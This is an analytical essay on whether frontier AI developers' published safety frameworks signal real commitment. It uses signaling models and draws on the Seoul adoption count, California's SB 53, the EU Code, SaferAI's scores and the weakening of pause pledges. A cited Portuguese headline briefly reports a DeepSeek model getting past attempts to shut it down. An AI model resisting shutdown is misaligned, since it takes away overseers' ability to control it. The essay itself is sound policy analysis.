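But careful reading may not be enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares ways to govern AI, says that the leading developers define safety, evaluate whether they meet their own standards, and interpret the results. If two developers set different thresholds and use different tests, a reader cannot easily compare how strong their frameworks are. The paper grades voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of its six dimensions and "strained" on the other two. It also claims that developers need not justify their safety decisions before any forum, which seems too sweeping now that California requires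 large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

Reading also takes time, which affects what developers can pool on. Wolitzky describes a model by Denti in which the reader must spend effort to look at the signal. If every sender chose the same demanding signal, the reader would learn nothing by looking and would stop, and the weaker senders would then drop the signal. Complete pooling on a demanding signal therefore can't last, although nearly all the weaker senders imitate the stronger ones if looking takes little enough effort.

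Anyone can check in a minute whether a company has a framework, but judging how strong it is may take days. Developers are therefore more likely to pool on having a framework than on what it contains. The parts few people read may even reveal more about a developer, because one that is committed and wants strict rules for its own staff has a reason to write them even if no outsider reads them.

### Does a strong text cost both types alike?

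The range of frameworks that can break the pool shrinks as imitation gets cheaper. When a less committed developer pays 3 per unit, the range runs from 2.5 to 6.5. The upper end stays at 6.5, but the lower end rises to 3.5 at 2 per unit and to 5.5 at 1.2 per unit, where a committed developer can gain at most 1 by leaving the pool. If both types pay 1, no framework can break the pool.

Developers that can revise their frameworks freely are in this last position, because a strong framework is then equally burdensome for both types. Readers who see one have no reason to move from their prior of 0.4, so writing it is wasted effort. If the words carry no burden, economists call them cheap talk. Sobel shows that cheap talk cannot get readers to treat the types differently when every type wants the same response from them. Here, every developer wants readers to think it is committed.

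Pooling can last even if signaling isn't equally difficult everywhere. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) models high- and low-ability applicants who show an employer a piece of work, such as a cover letter. They can write it themselves or pay for AI assistance, and the employer can't tell which they did. Low-ability applicants save more effort by using AI. Once they subscribe, improving the letter further takes them less effort than it takes a high-ability applicant who still writes by hand. A slightly better letter is then no evidence of ability, and a high-ability applicant must improve hers much more before it becomes relatively hard to imitate again.

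Vaccari proves that, under two conditions, a complete pool exists and passes the stricter test. Let p be the prior probability of high ability and R the reward for full recognition.

- The shared letter costs a low-ability applicant at most pR. Otherwise he would rather submit only the basic letter and let the employer identify him.
- A high-ability applicant would have to spend at least (1 − p)R more to get past the range of cheap imitation. That is all she could still gain from full recognition, so she doesn't try.

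With the worked example's prior of 0.4 and reward of 10, these limits are 4 and 6. If the shared letter costs a low-ability applicant more than pR but less than R, partial pooling can occur instead. The share of low-ability applicants who join is then p(1 − μ)/((1 − p)μ), where μ is the posterior. The same calculation gave 44% above.

Safety frameworks could have a similar range if developers can buy the appearance of strength. Suppose a less committed developer can buy text, test reports and advice that raise its framework's apparent strength from 0.5 to 6 for 0.5 per unit. It pays 3 per unit below that range and also above it, where promises are too specific to fake. A committed developer carries out what it publishes and pays 1 per unit throughout. The weakest framework that the less committed developer would refuse to copy then rises from 2.5 to about 7.1. The committed developer stops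 gaining at 6.5, so it has no reason to publish a framework strong enough to break the pool.

Vaccari's applicants can also offer evidence that AI cannot easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. Pooling lasts only if every applicant already supplies as much of this evidence as the employer can take. Otherwise, a high-ability applicant could reveal her ability by offering slightly more. Increasing employers' capacity for such trials can end complete pooling but still leave partial pooling. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is probably letting outsiders test its models.

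The theorem covers signals in general and leaves out much that matters for safety frameworks. Vaccari's model treats ability as fixed, but a developer's commitment can change with its management or finances. Each applicant in the model faces the employer only once, so nobody builds a reputation. The applicant also has nothing left to do after submitting her letter, while a developer still has to keep the promises in its published framework.

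Easy imitation also doesn't necessarily lead to pooling. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, where workers of all abilities are equally good at using AI, workers who can only buy AI output can still reveal their abilities, though the least able pool in some equilibria. For frameworks, it therefore matters whether consultants and ready-made templates make a framework easier to produce for all developers or mainly for those that don't intend to follow it.

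### Do audiences reward more than having a document?

Some audiences may be able to tell a strong framework from a weak one but have no use for the difference. A purchasing department might only need to confirm that a developer has one. A journalist counting how many companies kept their Seoul promise only needs to know which of them published something. A legal duty to publish works the same way if the authorities check only that the document exists. It penalizes developers that don't publish, even those whose silence nobody would have held against them, and adds nothing to the reward for a strong framework.

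In the extreme case, any document earns a reward of 4, however strong it is. Both types of developer then write the minimal document, even if every reader could grade frameworks perfectly. Better information would help a recruit who wants to know which developers are committed and can't find out, but it would not change the behaviour of an audience that doesn't care about the difference.

Most developers face mixed audiences. If all of them responded to a framework's strength, a committed developer could raise its reward from 4 to 10 by setting itself apart. If only some do, it gains only their share of that 6. Suppose that standing out also reduces any developer's reward by a fixed 1.2, for instance because it has to explain to investors why it has promised more than its rivals. Then audiences that care about strength must account for more than a fifth of the reward for a committed developer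 to benefit from standing out. A safety researcher choosing an employer has good reason to read a framework closely, but if people like her account for only a tenth of the reward, the most a committed developer can gain from impressing them is 0.6, which is less than the 1.2 it would lose.

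## Which developers have published frameworks since Seoul, and why

Many developers have not published a framework, so a developer without one stands out less than it would if all the others had published. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, either at the summit or later. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline for publishing, METR listed twelve of them as having published frameworks and six as having published nothing. The other two were IBM, which had only summarized its existing AI governance, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

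That appears to be the latest count of all twenty. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent but covers only nine leading developers, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, found no published framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai (which signed at Seoul as Zhipu). DeepSeek published one on December 3, 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

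| Developer | Seoul commitments | First published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed at the summit | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Signed at the summit | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed at the summit, as Google | May 2024 |
| Naver | Signed at the summit | 2024 |
| Magic | Signed later | 2024 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | Signed at the summit | February 2025 (xAI only a draft) |
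| Nvidia | Signed later | 2025 |
| IBM, Samsung | Signed at the summit | Related documents only, as of December 2025 |
| Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute | Signed at the summit | Not as of December 2025 |
| 01.AI, MiniMax | Signed later | Not as of December 2025 |
| Mistral AI, Z.ai | Signed at the summit | Not as of June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | December 2026 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Not as of June 2026 |

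Among the leading American companies, adoption is complete. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all have frameworks, as do Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia.

At the last full count, 12 of the 20 signatories (60%) had published frameworks. The signatories had promised to set thresholds for severe risks, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the 12 frameworks. Those from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none. Counting only the nine would lower the share to 45%.

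The share of frontier developers worldwide with frameworks depends on which developers one counts. Five of the institute's nine had frameworks in June 2026, and DeepSeek's brings the total to six. But the research firm SemiAnalysis counts nine leading developers in China alone, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Of these, DeepSeek has a framework, while Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai had none when METR or the institute last checked. Neither organization's list covers the other five: Baidu, ByteDance, Moonshot, StepFun and Tencent.

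Some of the companies without frameworks are close to the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at its release in June 2026. So a reader can assume that a leading American developer has a framework, but can't assume the same of a leading Chinese one.

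### How Seoul changed the incentives

Half of the twelve published in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, which was their deadline. METR's list then had eleven publishers, and Nvidia was still among the companies that had promised a framework but not produced one. If each company had published when its own models made a policy necessary, the dates would probably be more scattered. These six seem to have timed their frameworks to the deadline, and might not have published without it. A committed company would also have met the deadline, so publishing that month is weak evidence either way about a company's commitment.

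The Seoul summit also made it worse for a company's reputation not to publish a framework. Before the summit, a company without one wasn't breaking a promise. Afterwards, METR published a list of the signatories that hadn't published frameworks, which any journalist could use.

In the worked example, suppose that before Seoul, readers gave a silent developer a 35% chance of being committed, which earned it a reward of 3.5. If publishing a framework earned 4, a less committed developer gained 0.5 by publishing, enough to cover a framework of strength 0.17. Now suppose that the broken promise lowers the silent developer's chance to 15% and its reward to 1.5. A less committed developer then gains 2.5 by publishing, enough to cover a strength of up to 0.83. It has more reason to publish, even though readers think no better of frameworks than before.

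Easier drafting probably helped too, though templates arrived too late to explain most of the February publications. Developers writing in early 2025 could copy from the five existing frameworks and from METR's August 2024 comparison of three of them. METR (2025) later published a full sample framework for companies to adapt when preparing for the European rules. Another edition of the sample came with French and Chinese versions. Mistral and Z.ai could therefore have started from a text in their own language, but neither had published a framework by June 2026. Drafting was probably not what held them back, and a developer that uses a template still has to pay for the tests and security its framework promises.

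### What a missing framework tells a reader

Some signatories may no longer need a framework. Inflection AI lost most of its staff to Microsoft shortly before the Seoul summit, and 01.AI gave up training the largest models in early 2025.

For Chinese developers, national regulation is a plausible explanation. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess a frontier model's dangerous capabilities or publish the results. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* describes a system in which many safeguards come from the government rather than from voluntary company commitments. Official guidance from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), does warn that AI may start to improve itself faster than people can foresee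 or control, but SemiAnalysis found no mandatory duties in it that depend on a model's capability.

A Chinese developer may therefore do safety work without writing the kind of document American readers expect. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, to evaluate its V4 Pro model and promised not to alter or veto the findings, according to Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026). Tencent and Z.ai have also recently used outside evaluators. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mention a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance.

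Little of this work is visible, however. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that the nine Chinese developers had released since 2021 and could match published safety results to only 31, including nine that had results by launch. It gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the count doesn't show how much the countries differ. CAICT, a state research institute, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the reported results are anonymous. These results show how risky Chinese models are in general, but not which company is more careful.

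An invented example shows why silence means different things in the two countries. Suppose 40% of developers in each country are committed. In the United States, 98% of committed developers and 80% of the others publish a framework. In China, 20% of committed developers and 10% of the others do. Silence then lowers the probability that a developer is committed to about 6% in the United States, but only to 37% in China. Publishing raises it to 45% in the United States and 57% in China, so a framework can still be a useful signal where few companies write one.

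By this reasoning, readers should learn more from DeepSeek's policy than from another American framework. No summit promise obliged DeepSeek to publish the policy, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek sorts its unreleased models into three tiers by comparing them with other companies' models. If a model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model, a new ethics committee must approve the release of its weights.

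European law may have encouraged DeepSeek to publish its policy, though. The four risk areas are nearly the same as the four that the EU's Code of Practice tells companies always to consider, and the policy's title uses the EU's term "systemic risk". The public document is a summary, as the Code provides. This evidence is circumstantial, and the Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek had taken no public position on the Code. But if DeepSeek wrote the policy with European regulators in mind, it is weaker evidence that the company would make sacrifices when nobody is watching. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, also doubts whether companies will keep promises like these once safety conflicts with commercial interests.

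DeepSeek's policy also weakens two excuses for not publishing a framework. DeepSeek works under the same national rules as Alibaba and Z.ai, so those rules don't prevent publication. Releasing weights doesn't prevent it either, although frameworks usually require developers to protect their weights. DeepSeek assesses open release separately from its hosted service, and tests models for open release without the safeguards that run on its servers. Meta also published a framework while it was still releasing weights.

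Mistral has less excuse than Z.ai for not publishing a framework. It signed at Seoul and later signed the EU Code, which asks developers of the most advanced models to adopt one. Mistral may have a private framework, or its models may fall below the level at which the duty applies. But according to the Future of Life Institute, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", which is another reason to doubt that Mistral would make large sacrifices to avoid those risks. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Nobody in the corporate leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it. Signing a statement is easy, but Zhang's signature at least suggests that Z.ai's lack of a published framework doesn't come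 from contempt for the subject.

### What the law requires

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. The European and New York rules overlap with it.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models on the EU market | Companies that sign the Code adopt a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. They publish a summary only where assessing or reducing risks requires it | Duties apply since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
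| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Write, publish and comply with a framework. Fines reach $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, on much the same definition as California's | Publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

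Signing the EU's Code is voluntary, but complying with the AI Act is mandatory. *AI Act Documents* describes the Code's safety chapter as one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must comply with the Act by other means. A company can have a public framework without signing the Code, as Meta does, or sign the Code without having a public framework, as Mistral did.

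California's law doesn't cover every developer that has published a framework. Small developers such as Magic fall below its revenue threshold. Alibaba is far above the threshold, so whether the law binds it depends on how much computing power it used to train its models and whether California can enforce the law against a company based in China.

A company that the law covers must now publish a framework whatever its motives, so publishing one is no longer evidence of what those motives are. Frameworks that companies published before 2026 keep whatever value they had as evidence, because no law required them.

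### Do fines make promises stronger or vaguer?

SB 53 requires the developers it covers to publish a safety framework, and they can be fined for breaking it. This penalty should burden an imitator more than a committed developer. But a $1 million fine is small, at 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers and a far smaller share for the leading ones.

The law may matter more because it makes a breach easier to discover. In the earlier example, a less committed developer gains 10 by publishing a framework and loses 20 if caught breaking it. With a 30% chance of being caught, a fine that adds 0.1 to that loss raises the expected loss only from 6 to 6.03. But if official scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers raise the chance of being caught to 50%, the expected loss is 10.05, which is more than the developer gains by imitating more committed ones. A strong promise could then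 be a better signal than it was before the law.

But a developer can avoid this risk by making vague promises. Anyone with access to the records can check whether it ran a named test before a release, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that it broke a promise to use "appropriate safeguards". Committed developers also have a reason to be vague, because specific promises expose them to penalties for honest mistakes. If readers can't tell specific promises from vague ones, or don't reward the difference, committed and uncommitted developers will both choose vague wording. But Amazon's framework already contained the phrase "appropriate safeguards" before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't be the only cause of vagueness.

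Developers can also change a promise before they have to keep it. SB 53 allows them to revise their frameworks as long as they publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from 2026. Frequent revision can be a sign that a company is keeping its rules up to date, but it also means that a company may avoid the fine by removing a promise it no longer wants to keep.

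Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second document for legal compliance and kept their original framework alongside it. If courts treat only the second document as enforceable, each company can make its most ambitious promises in the original without risking a fine for breaking them. Readers would then have a reason to trust the compliance document more and the original less.

The compliance document can be the broader one. Anthropic's covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, neither of which has a capability threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the Future of Life Institute. It also gives figures for the harms it covers, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. The law seems to have made Anthropic's written commitments broader and some of them more precise. Two companies are too few to be sure, but so far the law seems better at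 securing basic coverage than at getting developers to commit to their strongest promises.

### Is a raised floor worth the lost signal?

Preventing disasters matters more than telling developers apart. Widespread publication could be worthwhile if it makes careless developers somewhat more careful, even if readers can no longer tell which developers are committed to safety. The similarity between DeepSeek's risk areas and the EU's suggests that a common minimum can spread beyond the companies that agreed to it. The Code's drafters hope for this, and call their safety chapter a possible starting point for global standards.

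The minimum standard for written frameworks is still low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks published after Seoul and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice of its peers would reach 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Developers could therefore raise the minimum considerably by using practices that at least one of them has already adopted.

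Whether a raised minimum makes up for the lost signal depends on what developers do. Suppose there are ten developers, and that each year the four committed ones each have a 1% chance of causing a severe incident and the other six each have a 2% chance, for a total of 0.16 expected incidents per year. If the six less committed developers follow a basic framework and their risk falls to 1.5%, the total falls to 0.13. If readers could instead tell the two types apart, and pressure from recruits, customers and regulators made two of the six as careful as the committed ones, the total would fall only to 0.14, so in this example the raised minimum reduces risk more than the signal would.

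But the result depends on the six developers following what they publish. If only three do, the total is 0.145, less than the signal would have been worth. At least four must follow their frameworks for the total to match the signal's value. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found many commitments too vague to determine whether companies had kept them, so readers can't easily check how many do.

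The floor must also cover the developers that pose the greatest risk. If one of the six has no framework and a 10% chance of causing an incident, small improvements at the other five won't offset that risk. Gaps among developers of strong open-weight models are especially serious because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. DeepSeek's policy closes one such gap, at least in writing. Z.ai promised a framework at Seoul but had not published one as of June 2026.

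Raising the floor helps less if committed developers relax their stricter practices, as some may if they get no credit for them. In the example, if the annual chance of an incident at each of the four committed developers rises from 1% to 1.5%, they add 0.02 expected incidents per year and cancel two thirds of the gain from raising the floor. There are signs of such a decline. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Competition could have caused this even if readers could tell the companies apart perfectly, but a committed developer that expects no credit for stricter practices has one less reason to resist competitive pressure.

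## What the differences between published frameworks reveal

When every developer publishes a framework, publishing one is no longer evidence of commitment, but its contents might be. A well-known economic argument supports this. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. The sellers could stay silent but couldn't lie. Economists use the term *verifiable disclosure* for publishing information that readers can check, rather than promises they must take on trust.

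Suppose three developers have good, middling and poor safety practices. Readers who knew which was which would give them rewards of 8, 5 and 2. Each developer can publish an accurate record of its practices for free, or publish nothing. If all three stay silent, readers can't tell them apart and each gets the average of 5. But the silence doesn't last:

1. The good developer publishes its record and gets 8 instead of 5.
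2. Readers now know that a silent developer is middling or poor, so silence earns 3.5. The middling developer publishes and gets 5.
3. Only the poor developer is still silent, so readers know what it is and give it 2. It would get 2 for publishing as well, so a summit promise or a small fine is enough to make it publish too.

This process is called *unraveling*. All three developers end up publishing, as they would in a pool, but readers know exactly how good each one is. If safety frameworks worked this way, universal publication would be the best outcome for readers.

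For that to happen, readers must understand the contents and be able to check them. If they can't check, the poor developer copies the good developer's record, all three make the same claims, and each gets 5. If they can check but only half of the reward comes from readers who understand the difference, the developers get 6.5, 5 and 3.5. The gap between best and worst is then half what it was, and the poor developer is better off publishing than staying silent.

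Publishing must also do developers little harm. If it lowers each developer's payoff by 2, perhaps because a detailed record helps attackers or plaintiffs, the good developer still publishes and ends up with 6. The middling one would end up with only 3, less than the 3.5 it gets by staying silent, so it doesn't publish and readers can't tell it from the poor one.

Frameworks only partly fit this theory because they mix facts with promises. Anyone can check whether a company has named an executive responsible for its framework, and an auditor could check whether Amazon uses the encryption standards it lists. But nobody can check today whether a developer will stop training a dangerous model two years from now. For promises, we have to ask again whether a less committed developer would have found the same words too burdensome to publish.

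The buyers in these models assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out. A reader who did the same would treat a promise to test AI models "regularly" as a promise to test them rarely, because a company that tested every month would have said so. This reading is too harsh, since committed companies also have legal reasons to be vague, but it is a better starting point than assuming the best.

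### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has made the most detailed comparison of what frameworks contain. It released ratings in July 2025, which Semafor reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the full method and results for the twelve companies that had published frameworks as they promised in Seoul.

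The researchers took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and turned it into 65 criteria. These fall into four groups of equal weight:

- *Risk identification* covers which dangers a company looks for and how it expects them to cause harm.
- *Risk analysis and evaluation* covers how much risk it accepts and how it measures that risk.
- *Risk treatment* covers its safeguards and how it monitors them.
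- *Risk governance* covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them.

With twelve companies, this gives 780 scores. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. The scale also has steps at 10%, 75% and 90%. A company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will". SaferAI then averages the scores, giving more weight to the criteria it considers more important.

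| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
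| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

SaferAI set an aspirational standard that older industries took decades to develop, so even the imaginary company in the last row, which copies the best existing practice on every criterion, scores little more than half the available marks. The differences between the scores are therefore more informative than how low they are.

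The researchers accept that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency. The study also gives the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so a company that thinks it was scored unfairly can challenge the specific reasoning.

Such disagreements could change the order of neighbours in the table, so that order means little, but the gap between top and bottom is too large for them to explain. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one score from 25% to 50% would add roughly 0.4 points to a company's total. Three such changes would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. Cohere would need 68 to catch up with Anthropic, which is more than the number of criteria.

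The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a separate reason for caution about G42's third place. Even if both sides were completely honest, a company that takes drafting advice from its future examiner is likely to cover what the examiner looks for.

The scores cover only what companies have written, so a company with careful staff but a thin document scores badly, while a company can score well by publishing strong commitments that it then ignores. SaferAI cites xAI as an example of ignored commitments, because it promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public summary of a model's properties and test results). Each score also applies to a particular version of a company's policy. Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 policy, before a rewrite removed its unilateral pause commitment.

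### What the spread shows

METR found substantial differences between the frameworks as well as common elements. For instance, Nvidia and Cohere emphasize risks in particular fields of use as well as catastrophic risks. If developers have pooled, they have pooled on having a framework and on some of its parts.

A reader can't use four of SaferAI's criteria to pick out a committed developer. All twelve companies scored 0% on promising outside evaluators that they can publish findings without interference. None scored above 10% on setting a measurable target for its safeguards, such as the highest acceptable success rate for attempts to get around them. Nine scored 0% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. By contrast, ten scored at least 50% on explaining how they decide whether to release a model.

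Other criteria do divide the companies. Anthropic scored 100% and Naver 90% on how often they promise to test their models, while seven companies scored 10% or less. Only Anthropic has described a dedicated executive for its framework in any detail. Amazon scored highest on security measures, at 74%, while xAI and Naver scored zero.

Frameworks can differ in wording for many reasons besides commitment. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, and its framework names encryption products it already sells. xAI is the only company to have published a step-by-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological weapon, yet it has the lowest score for safeguards.

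If one underlying quality, such as commitment, explained most of the differences, companies that scored high in one group of criteria would tend to score high in the others. Across all twelve companies, the correlation between risk identification and governance is about 0.5, which fits that idea, but it falls to zero without Anthropic and OpenAI. Among the remaining ten, risk identification is also almost unrelated to safeguards (0.1), though safeguards and governance are somewhat correlated (0.4). Ten companies are too few for precise figures, but Anthropic and OpenAI seem to differ somewhat from the rest, and the differences among the other ten seem to reflect mostly what each happened to be good at or chose to write about.

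On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. G42, for example, scored 90% both for promising annual external audits and for its committee of managers who oversee AI risk. The study suggests that the leading companies could learn from such examples, but that companies further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

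The second explanation would reverse the signaling argument. Suppose that any developer would lose 10 units by stopping a dangerous model, and that a leading developer has an 80% chance of building such a model while its current framework is in force. Its promise to stop carries an expected loss of 8, while the same promise carries an expected loss of 0.5 for a company with a 5% chance. The second company could then publish a much stronger text with much less commitment. Promises to stop are therefore comparable only between developers with similarly capable models.

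The ranking also changes when raters look beyond the text. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. According to the same study, the website AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety practices, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI attributes this to Meta's more explicit commitments on some subjects and Google DeepMind's greater reliance on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

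### One specific clause and one vague one

Two companies' thresholds for the same danger show how much wording matters. Several developers worry about AI systems that speed up AI research, because safety work might not keep pace. OpenAI set one of its thresholds at an improvement as large as the step from its o1 model to o3, achieved in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework refers to AI "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

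If AI tripled the pace of research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, an outsider who knew this could tell that OpenAI had not reached its threshold, which requires a fivefold speed-up. Neither the outsider nor a regulator could tell whether Google DeepMind had reached its own threshold, because the company would have to decide what "substantially" means and which past period to compare with.

Google DeepMind's version 2.0 was clearer because it gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example, so a tripling would have counted. That made the old clause stricter than OpenAI's, while the new one could be stricter or looser. A precise clause is easier to check, but it isn't necessarily demanding. SaferAI acknowledges that, under its own method, a company can earn a good score for a well-defined threshold that is too high to catch dangerous models in time.

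Precise clauses are also harder to maintain. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one test for automated AI research is whether progress runs at double the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. AI must also plausibly be responsible for much of the doubling. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The second revision settled an open question by deciding that a speedup in research from AI wouldn't count if slower progress in other areas kept the overall pace the same.

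A suspicious reader could conclude that Anthropic moved a threshold as it got close to reaching it, while a more charitable one could conclude that its engineers found their definition didn't describe the danger they feared. Anthropic published the change and the reason, so readers can at least debate both interpretations. Google DeepMind can go for years without amending the words "historical rates", and that stability isn't evidence of anything. Counting revisions therefore makes the more precise company look worse than it should.

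Measurement causes problems even when a framework is well worded. Anthropic (2026) reported, in explaining its February 2026 rewrite, that its fixed capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

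### How Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment

Of all the pause commitments, Anthropic's is the easiest to follow over time, since the company publishes a list of its changes.

In the first version of its framework, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The October 2024 version kept this promise but loosened the testing requirements. Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It also lengthened the time between full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to improve their methods.

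In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, and that same month it activated the standard for the first time. Anthropic argued that the threats in question came from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. That may well be right, but readers have reason to look harder at a safeguard when a company narrows it just before it takes effect.

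The May 2025 policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's models would then add little risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The pause commitment therefore already depended partly on competitors before Anthropic gave up the unilateral version.

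That happened on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect, with a new appendix on competitors. In the current wording, Anthropic describes three situations:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay a model until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
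- If it has strong evidence that all competitors at the frontier have contained that risk, it will match or exceed their overall standard and delay its own models until it does.
- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic ties to its threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help an expert team create a new biological weapon, but couldn't automate research, triggers neither. Anthropic still promises safeguards for such a model, but no longer promises to stop if they prove inadequate.

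There is also a large gap between the first situation and the second. If several companies are close together and one of them is careless, Anthropic isn't in the lead and its competitors aren't all safe, so it has no duty to delay. This is a realistic possibility. If five rivals each had an independent 80% chance of containing the risk, the chance that all five would do so is only 33%. Anthropic considers a race against weakly protected rivals likely enough to prepare for. In April 2026 it added that it might pause even where the appendix doesn't require it to, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which is not a commitment.

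The second situation also requires Anthropic to know how safe its competitors are, and the company admits that it will often lack this information. If frameworks are too vague for outsiders to judge, rivals can't judge them either. A pledge to be careful if competitors are careful has little force when nobody can find out whether they are.

### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta changed

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their pause pledges, and its reviewers complained that the goalposts kept moving. Axios adds, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that its panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share that concern. The wording of the frameworks supports the finding, but the four companies'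 changes differ more than it suggests.

OpenAI still had a recognizable pause commitment when SaferAI scored it, but that commitment alone doesn't show most of the framework's limits. The company promised to "halt further development" of a model at its Critical level until it had adequate safeguards, but made no equivalent promise to withdraw a model already in use. The framework lets OpenAI consider what competitors do when judging whether its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", and can make them without the internal advisory group that reviews the evidence. OpenAI had also dropped a plan from its 2023 trial version for a team to look for new categories of risk.

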